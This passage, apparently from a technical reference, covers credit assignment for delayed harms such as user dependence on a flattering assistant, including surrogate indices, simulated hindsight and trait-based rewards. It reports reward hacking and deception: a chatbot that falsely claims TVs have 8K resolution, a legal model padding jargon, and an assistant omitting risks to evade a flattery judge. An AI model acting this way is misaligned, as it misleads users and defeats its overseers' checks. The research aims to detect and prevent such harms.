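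*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) relies on a language model's prior knowledge of causes. Its "explanatory world model" is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads a finished episode, lists the earlier events that plausibly contributed to the outcome, and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. A program discards events with low weights and divides the reward among the rest in proportion to their weights. The method can then repeat this process for each remaining event, so that the event's own causes also receive credit.

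In the paper's example from Crafter, a survival game, the agent earned 0.5 points for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone, but received all 4 points at the end of the episode. The program first moved the points back to the three achievements, then passed some of them on to earlier steps, such as placing a table and making a pickaxe. In episodes of up to 1,000 steps, this method earned about twice as much as LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit. PPO without redistribution did barely better than random play.

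The method works less well when the language model doesn't know what the events are. In Corcoll and colleagues' tests on film recommendations, it did better than training on a separate reward for each film, but this advantage depended on the titles, and performance dropped when the researchers hid them. On short videos identified only by anonymous codes, the method did worse than training on separate rewards.

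They also tried it on the recommendation system of a large streaming service. The trained system reproduced recommendations from past logs 3.75 times as often as the baseline (95% confidence interval 2.62 to 5.79), and did similarly well on recommendations that users had followed up by streaming more. No user received the new recommendations, so the test doesn't show that they would have caused anyone to listen more.

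If a conversation reveals that a user is lonely, a language model might identify loneliness as the reason for the user's dependence. But the program can only move the harm to events in the log or leave it at the end, and neither option correctly accounts for the part that loneliness caused. If the language model's output also reflected a common but mistaken belief about comfort, that belief would become part of the reward.

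The methods leave different errors uncorrected:

| Method | How it assigns credit | What can still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative return decomposition | Learns which recorded variables influence the reward | Causes outside the recorded state; effects that cancel |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Compares an action's probability before and after a later state is known | Causes outside the state; states that record past actions |
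| COCOA | Makes the same comparison for a reward | Causes outside the state; outcomes that combine many rewards |
| Explanatory world models | A language model names plausible causes | Causes that it doesn't see or misjudges |

### Other users and newer versions

So far we have assumed that each user's outcome depends only on their own circumstances and the answers they received, but users also influence each other. Suppose the assistant encourages Anna to bring all her worries to it, and she stops calling her friend Ben. Ben becomes lonelier, although the assistant has only ever given him recipes. If the developer has one label per user, the decomposition will attribute Ben's loneliness to the recipes.

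Statisticians call this interference. A bag that contained both friends' answers would at least include the answers that caused the harm. With one bag per town, most such influences would stay within a bag, but the developer would have far fewer labels, and the decomposition would have to identify Anna's answers among everyone else's.

The model may also change before the label arrives. Suppose 50% of the harm from a month's answers appears in the same month, 30% in the next and 20% in the month after that. A flattering version of the assistant, whose answers eventually raise reliance by 0.06 points for each month of use, runs until the end of February. A harmless version replaces it on 1 March. The March survey still shows a rise of $0.3 \times 0.06 + 0.2 \times 0.06 = 0.03$ points from the February and January answers. A developer who matched the March survey with the March answers would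 blame the harmless version for this rise, which is half the harm from a month of the old version's use.

The developer could put three months of answers in each bag to learn how the harm is spread over time, but this adds unknowns. Any change in users that coincides with a release, such as at the start of a school year, will also look like an effect of the new version.

Causal credit can go out of date too. Meulemans and colleagues note that $P(a \mid s, u)$ depends on the policy, so it shifts during training. They reduce the problem by giving the network the policy's current action probabilities as an extra input. COCOA adapts more easily when the value of an outcome changes. When the treasure in one test became poisonous after 60,000 episodes, the version that recognises objects by their features adapted almost at once, because it had already learned which actions led to the treasure.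 Similarly, a developer who had learned what leads to reliance could decide later how harmful it was.

### Giving groups different versions

Random assignment removes confounding by users' prior circumstances. If users get the comforting assistant by lottery, the groups with and without it will contain about the same share of lonely people, even if nobody knows who they are. In the example at the start of this section, the average rise in a group without comforting answers would be 0, 0.18 or 0.216 points, depending on which row of the table is true.

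Groups also make large surveys useful again. In the earlier flattery example, the harm $\delta$ of the trait was hard to estimate because the share of flattering answers hardly differed between large random bags. Now suppose that half of the $M$ labels come from groups that never receive the trait, and half from groups that always do. The share is then either 0 or 1, and its variance is 1/4 however large the bags are. The noise in a label still has a variance of $\sigma^2/N + \tau^2$, so the squared standard error of $\delta$ becomes

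$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{4\,(\sigma^2/N + \tau^2)}{M}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\tau = 0.01$, a million answers per label and the same target of 0.005 for the standard error, the developer needs

$$M = \frac{4 \times (0.000001 + 0.0001)}{0.005^2} \approx 16$$

labels. The difference from random bags grows with the size of the bags:

| Answers per label ($N$) | Labels needed, random bags | Labels needed, assigned groups |
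|---|---|---|
| 100 | 162,000 | 1,616 |
| 10,000 | 320,000 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 million | 16 |

If each user gets 30 answers a month, a million answers come from about 33,000 users, so 16 groups would need about 530,000 people. An assistant with a million users could collect all the labels in one month, provided the harm appeared that quickly. The groups would also experience the same holidays and news. Anything that affects all groups equally cancels when the developer compares them, so only differences between groups contribute to $\tau$.

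An average effect may hide opposite effects on different people. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a gambler choosing between two machines, where the gambler's inclination carries information about which one will pay. The gambler would have won three times as often by always playing the machine they were not inclined to choose. The paper proposes recording which action the agent was about to take and choosing the best action given that intention. A developer could similarly record what the unmodified assistant would have answered, then measure the effect of comfort separately for people who would normally have received it and those who would not.

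A developer can turn the result of an experiment into a per-response reward without learning a decomposition. If flattery turns out to cause a harm of $\delta$ per answer, the developer can subtract $\delta$ from the reward of each flattering answer. This assumes that all flattering answers are about equally harmful. The developer could fit a decomposition to the groups to look for finer distinctions, but only the differences that the developer assigned are free of confounding. Within each group, lonely users still receive different answers than other users do.

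### Holding one version long enough

A developer who can't run several versions at once can serve them one after another, in long runs like those of Pike-Burke and colleagues. Their algorithm gives every remaining action a run, drops those whose average reward is clearly too low, and repeats with a stricter standard.

At the start of a run, some rewards from the previous action are still arriving. At the end, some rewards from the current action haven't arrived yet. If the average delay is $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ rounds (here $\tau$ is a delay and not the shared error), about that many rewards enter the run and about as many leave it. When delays are limited and a run of $n$ rounds is longer than the longest delay, the expected average is therefore roughly

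$$\mu_{\text{current}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}{n}\,(\mu_{\text{previous}} - \mu_{\text{current}})$$

where $\mu$ is an action's true average reward. With an average delay of four weeks and a run of 40 weeks, the contamination is only a tenth of the difference between the two versions. Between phases, the algorithm also has a "bridge period", during which it keeps playing one of the surviving actions and discards all the rewards that arrive. A developer could likewise ignore the surveys taken just after a switch.

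If the learner knows the average delay and an upper limit on delays that isn't too large, its regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions is at most, apart from constants,

$$\sqrt{KT \log K} + K\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

For two actions, an average delay of 50 and 250,000 rounds, the first term is about 589 and the delay term is about 100. Quadrupling the number of rounds would double the first term and leave the delay term unchanged, so the delay matters less as the number of rounds grows. If the learner knows only the average delay, the delay term also grows with $\log T$. Highly variable delays are harder to handle. In a simulation with exponentially distributed delays averaging 50 rounds, the version of the algorithm that uses the variance of the delays had only just dropped the worse action after 250,000 rounds.

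The proof assumes that each reward depends only on the action that produced it. This assumption fails when users carry their reliance from one version to the next, or when a holiday falls within one run. Parallel groups avoid the holiday problem, but each group still has to keep its version for much longer than the harm takes to appear.

### What experiments cost

Sixteen labels can determine at most an overall average and the effects of 15 traits, and only if those effects are additive. In practice they may determine fewer, because the developer has to switch each trait on and off without changing the others. An assistant that flatters less may also become colder or more concise. The survey then measures the combined effect of these changes, as it did when Chai compared its reward models.

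Spillover between groups distorts the result. Suppose flattery causes a harm of 0.008 through a user's own answers and another 0.002 through the user's friends if they all use the flattering version. When the lottery assigns people one by one, users in both groups have about the same mixture of friends, so the harm through friends cancels and the experiment measures 0.008 instead of 0.010. The developer could assign each town to a single version, but towns differ more than random groups do. If that raised $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.05, the number of labels needed would rise from 16 to 400.

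The experiment also requires giving half the groups an assistant that the developer suspects is harmful, and one that always flatters people would be hard to justify. It would be more acceptable to leave some groups with the current version, which flatters in one answer out of ten, and remove the flattery for the rest. If flattery is harmful, nobody would then be worse off than before. But the difference between the groups would be ten times smaller, so the developer would need 100 times as many labels, or about 1,600. Removing a trait can also do harm, as it would if comforting answers made lonely users less reliant.

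Researchers can stop a medical trial early if patients in one group do badly. But if a harm takes months to appear, users will already have received most of the harmful answers by the time the first survey gives researchers a reason to stop.

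## What can stand in for missing labels?

Early measurements, simulated consequences and prior knowledge about harmful traits can each replace some of the labels that a developer can't wait for. Each depends on an assumption that the developer can check only with late labels. These estimates are also safer for auditing a model than for training it, because training tends to exploit errors in the reward.

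### Early measurements

Researchers testing a cancer drug often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; working paper 2019) combines several surrogates into one prediction of the late outcome.

The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment and records who received the treatment, along with the early measurements $S$ and background characteristics $X$, such as age. The other covers different people and records $S$, $X$ and the late outcome $Y$, but not the treatment. A regression on the second set gives the surrogate index:

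$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. Their estimate of the late effect is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people.

Suppose a developer wants to know how flattery affects dependence after a year. Among last year's users, each extra daily session in the first month predicted 0.2 points more dependence, and each extra weekly hour with friends predicted 0.1 points less. In a one-month experiment, flattery adds half a session a day and reduces time with friends by one hour a week. The estimated effect after a year is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ points.

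This estimate is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must be free of confounders, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must predict dependence equally well in both sets of data, an assumption called comparability. Finally, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through what the early measurements capture, an assumption called surrogacy. If flattery weakened people's confidence in their own judgement, and this made them dependent months later without changing their sessions or friendships, the index would miss that effect. Researchers can't detect such a failure from the two sets of data, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

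Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had followed participants for nine years. In Riverside, random assignment to the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late outcomes and fitted an index to data from 13,725 people in three other places.

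| Quarters of early data | Average effect in those quarters | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, while extrapolating the early effect would have overestimated it by more than five points. With one quarter, the index found only about a sixth of the effect, because the early measurements didn't yet capture the rest. A check against the late outcomes showed that they still missed a significant part of the programme's effect after three quarters, but almost none after six. Comparability failed a statistical test even with six quarters, although the estimate was good. Athey and colleagues couldn't have known that six quarters were enough without the late outcomes, so they propose building a library of indices that have matched the results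 of long studies.

An index can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change might increase engagement among loyal subscribers but slightly reduce it among those likely to cancel, so that average engagement rises while retention falls. The same could happen with dependence. Suppose a new version of an assistant gives 90% of users an extra hour a week with friends, but takes an hour away from the 10% who are at risk of becoming dependent. Average time with friends rises by 0.8 hours, so the index predicts less dependence. But the 90% were never going to become dependent, and the people at risk are now worse off.

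Experience in industry is more encouraging, with an important exception. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

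The exceptions often involve the quality of content. When Facebook switched off most of its quality filters for a random group of users, their activity was higher than normal after a month but lower after two years. Turning off the filters against clickbait and pages full of adverts had the biggest effect. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell at first but had recovered after three months. Like clickbait, flattery may appeal to people at first, so early engagement could be especially misleading about its long-term effect.

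A permanent change causes another problem, which Sigerson and colleagues list as an open challenge. The change keeps acting after the early measurements end, so those measurements can't capture its whole effect. In the invented example of the flattering assistant, reliance rises by 0.06 points a month. If the monthly effects added up, reliance would be 0.72 points higher after a year, but an index that carried forward only the first month's rise would predict an increase of 0.06.

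Recommendation systems already use surrogates as training signals. *GenRec* (2026) describes a Netflix recommendation model built on a language model. Separate reward models estimate how strongly an action, such as watching a film, correlates with long-term satisfaction, and training gives more weight to actions with higher estimates. At Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines positive signals, such as long sessions and interest in new subjects, with negative ones that predict poor long-term outcomes. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that predicting whether people return to saved items improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users.

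*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives some evidence that the choice of surrogate matters. A policy optimised on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy. A policy based on a surrogate index gave similar results to one based on actual revenue over 18 months, but Sigerson and colleagues note that this comparison had little statistical power.

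Surrogates shorten the wait, but they don't solve the pooling problem. To fit an index, a developer needs each person's late outcome linked to their early measurements. If it has only population averages, it must estimate the index from a handful of bags. Once it has an index based on logs, however, it can calculate a monthly score for every user without a questionnaire. A million users would then supply a million labels a month, each covering about 30 responses, but any error in the index would affect all of them.

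### Simulated hindsight

A language model can also simulate the consequences of an answer for a judge to consider when evaluating it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method to train chatbots to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, a simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. After they talk, the customer buys one of the products or none. In ordinary RLHF, a judge would compare two such conversations at this point. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a "world model" first simulates what happens next, for example that the customer finds out whether the television has 8K resolution, and then the judge chooses the better conversation. The language model Llama-3.1-70B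 served as both the judge and the world model, and each task had 10,000 comparisons for training.

Immediate ratings depend on what customers expect, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. The simulated outcome depends on what the customer bought, not on what the chatbot claimed about it. Errors in the world model are therefore unrelated to the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting its claims. Liang and colleagues prove that comparisons made with hindsight become more accurate as the simulated period gets longer, provided the judge's choices are rational but noisy in a particular way.

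The measure of success is the customer's real utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained with PPO, with ratings rescaled to between −1 and 1.

| Training signal | Satisfaction rating | Real utility |
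|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Simulated hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but led to very bad purchases. In one example, the chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did. Hindsight training kept most of its benefit even when the 7-billion-parameter model served as its own world model.

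Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama-3 chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight feedback, with 200 people. Right after their decisions, people rated the two about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. With the first chatbot, 64% of buyers regretted their purchase, compared with 23% with the second. The participants had been told what to want and didn't have to live with what they bought, but the difference is large.

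The consequences in this experiment were easy to simulate because a table already recorded whether each television had 8K resolution. No such table exists for dependence, so a world model would have to predict how an answer changes a person, and it would need to take the answer as input. The simulated outcome would then no longer be independent of the chatbot's words, and a chatbot might learn to write answers that the world model wrongly predicts are harmless. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple query may not capture complicated causes over a long period.

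A simulation can show population effects that nobody has measured, as long as those effects follow from known facts about individuals. For example, if researchers know how often pupils adopt an opinion that an assistant suggests, they can calculate how similar a class's essays will become. They could also simulate how loneliness spreads among friends. But a simulation can't supply an individual effect that nobody knows. If each flattering answer really raises reliance by 0.02 points but the world model sets that effect to zero, a simulation of a million users will give a very precise estimate of zero. Simulated labels would be most useful for harms whose individual effects have already been measured in an experiment.

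### A few traits instead of a whole reward model

A language model's general knowledge can also reduce how much a reward model has to learn. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaRe, a method that uses this knowledge to choose the reward model's inputs and learns the rest through return decomposition.

In LaRe, GPT-4o reads a description of a task and of each variable in the state. It writes several programs that calculate factors likely to matter for the reward, then combines these into a better program. The system runs this program on sample states and sends any error messages back to GPT-4o until the program works. For a task in which a simulated humanoid robot has to stand up, GPT-4o's factors included the torso's height and stability, and how safely the robot moved.

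The program turns each step into a short list of factors, $\phi(s_t, a_t)$, and a small network $f$ converts the list into a proxy reward. Training fits only the network, using the least-squares loss with $f(\phi(s_t, a_t))$ in place of $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$.

For the standing robot, the program reduced 376 state variables to between five and six factors on average. These factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the true step reward, compared with 0.20 for the original variables.

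Qu and colleagues tested LaRe with five random seeds on four MuJoCo tasks and six multi-agent tasks. The returns were sums of step rewards, as in most earlier tests. LaRe learned faster than ordinary least-squares decomposition, randomized return decomposition, IRCR and Diaster on the MuJoCo tasks, and it did best on the multi-agent tasks. In some tasks, it beat training with the true reward given at every step. Qu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o's factors included aspects of good movement, such as stability, that the true reward left out.

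One control experiment in the LaRe paper is especially relevant to a developer with few labels. It replaced the network with a plain sum of the factors and used the returns only to decide whether each factor should count as positive or negative. This worked less well than full LaRe but better than training on the undivided return.

In theory, fewer unknowns require fewer labels. Qu and colleagues adapt Efroni and colleagues' regret bound by replacing the number of state–action pairs with the number of distinct values that the factors can take. The number of episodes implied by the bound grows with the square of this number, so reducing the 20 pairs in the earlier example to 5 distinct values would lower it from 40,000 to 2,500. The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the factors. If GPT-4o omitted a factor that mattered, more episodes wouldn't correct the omission.

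For an assistant, the counterpart is the approach suggested earlier, in which a judge model scores each response on a few traits and the surveys determine only their weights. With $k$ traits, the proxy reward would be

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, z_j(x, y)$$

Here $z_j$ is the score for trait $j$, and the weight $w_j$ is negative if the trait is harmful. With five traits and a constant, there are six unknowns.

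Six labels would determine six unknowns only if the labels contained no noise and the mix of traits differed enough between bags. With ordinary random bags, the developer would still need the 160,000 labels calculated earlier. If the developer instead varied the traits in a balanced way between large groups, and the traits' effects were additive, it could use the 16 labels from the earlier group experiment to measure all five effects as precisely as one.

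The judge's mistakes also affect the weights. Suppose half of all responses flatter, and the judge flags 80% of these but also 10% of the others. Then 89% of flagged responses flatter, compared with 18% of unflagged ones. Because that difference is only 71 percentage points, the developer would estimate about 71% of the true harm of a flattering response. This error would be tolerable if it stayed the same during training.

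### Training against an estimate

A reward estimate can be accurate on existing responses and still become misleading once it is used in training. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues studied this with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward in their study first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, then declined. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed. Methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model show the same rise and fall.

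In some cases, the true reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes training a model for legal reasoning on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The model added more of these features until its responses reached the length limit. The real utility of Liang and colleagues' chatbot even fell steadily as its immediate ratings rose.

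Even unbiased estimates lead to this kind of error, because training favours whatever the estimates happen to exaggerate. The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose training changes each of $k$ traits in proportion to its estimated weight, and each estimate has a random error with standard deviation $s$. The predicted and actual improvements are then, on average, proportional to

$$\text{predicted: } \sum_j w_j^2 + k s^2 \qquad\qquad \text{actual: } \sum_j w_j^2$$

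The term $ks^2$ appears because training changes each trait in the direction of the error in its estimated effect, and the predicted improvement includes that change. Suppose only one trait is harmful, with an effect of 0.01, and the standard error is 0.005. With five traits, the predicted improvement is 2.25 times the actual one. With 100 traits, it is 26 times the actual one, and most of what training changes makes no difference to users.

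Harm can also move to traits that nobody measures. Suppose users' approval adds 1 point to the reward for an openly flattering answer, and a penalty for flattery subtracts 1.5. The total is -0.5, which is less than the 0 a plain answer gets. But the assistant could also flatter a weak business plan by leaving out its main risks. If this gained 0.9 points of approval and the judge noticed it only one time in five, the average penalty would be 0.3 and the average reward 0.6. The assistant would learn to omit the risks, and the judge would report much less flattery, although users might be as badly misled as before.

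Proxies can also stop predicting the outcomes they stand in for. Sigerson and colleagues describe a case that one participant called "metric gaming". Engagement after seven days may have predicted engagement after 60 in past experiments. If a company then sends everyone a notification on the seventh day, it raises the early number without changing whatever had connected it to the later one. An index for notifications can also become outdated as the notifications change. Long conversations might likewise be a good sign of dependence until an assistant learns to keep its conversations short.

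Developers can retrain a reward model on new feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a literature survey, reports that this slows the growth of the gap between proxy and true reward, but that each round helps less than the last. Retraining is also much slower when the feedback is a population survey. Gao and colleagues could see when the true reward began to fall because they could calculate it for any response. A developer who trains against a delayed harm would miss that point, and might learn of it only from a survey months after release.

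### Auditing and data selection

These problems are a reason to use the estimates without training on them. In an audit, a developer might score a million conversations and ask staff to read the 1,000 with the highest estimated harm. If half of these were harmless, the staff would waste time, but the assistant would not learn to exploit the errors. The judge would also be scoring the kind of responses the developer had tested it on.

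Estimates can also help a developer choose between finished versions of an assistant. Platforms mostly use surrogates this way, and Sigerson and colleagues note that a biased index can still support good decisions. An error in the estimated size of an effect doesn't matter if the developer still chooses the better version. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which examines the 200 Netflix tests, concludes that the benefit of running more and faster tests probably outweighs the greater reliability of waiting.

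As a middle option between auditing and reinforcement learning, a developer could use the harm estimates to select training data. The examples with the highest estimated harm would be left out or given less weight, much as *GenRec* weights viewers' actions. The model then learns from existing examples instead of searching for new responses that score well, which limits how far it can exploit the estimates. But if the developer repeated the selection every month on the latest model's own responses, the process would gradually train the model to score well on the estimates.

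Auditing alone does not change the policy. In the invented example, the assistant gives 3 million flattering answers a month, so a developer who only monitors it for six months allows another 18 million. Training on imperfect estimates can do better. For example, training on simulated hindsight raised customers' utility from negative to positive.

Acting on an audit also brings back some of the pressure that auditing was supposed to avoid. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally harmful versions, and each audit score has a standard error of 0.005. If the developer releases the version with the best score, it will appear about 0.009 points less harmful than average purely by chance, which is almost as large as the 0.01 effect the developer was trying to detect.

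A developer could reduce this risk by penalizing only traits that an experiment has confirmed to be harmful, keeping the penalty small, and leaving a separate judge and some of the surveys out of training. It could then randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the two groups' survey results. If the judge's flattery scores fall but reliance rises as fast as before, either the judge is missing some of the flattery or flattery wasn't causing the rise.
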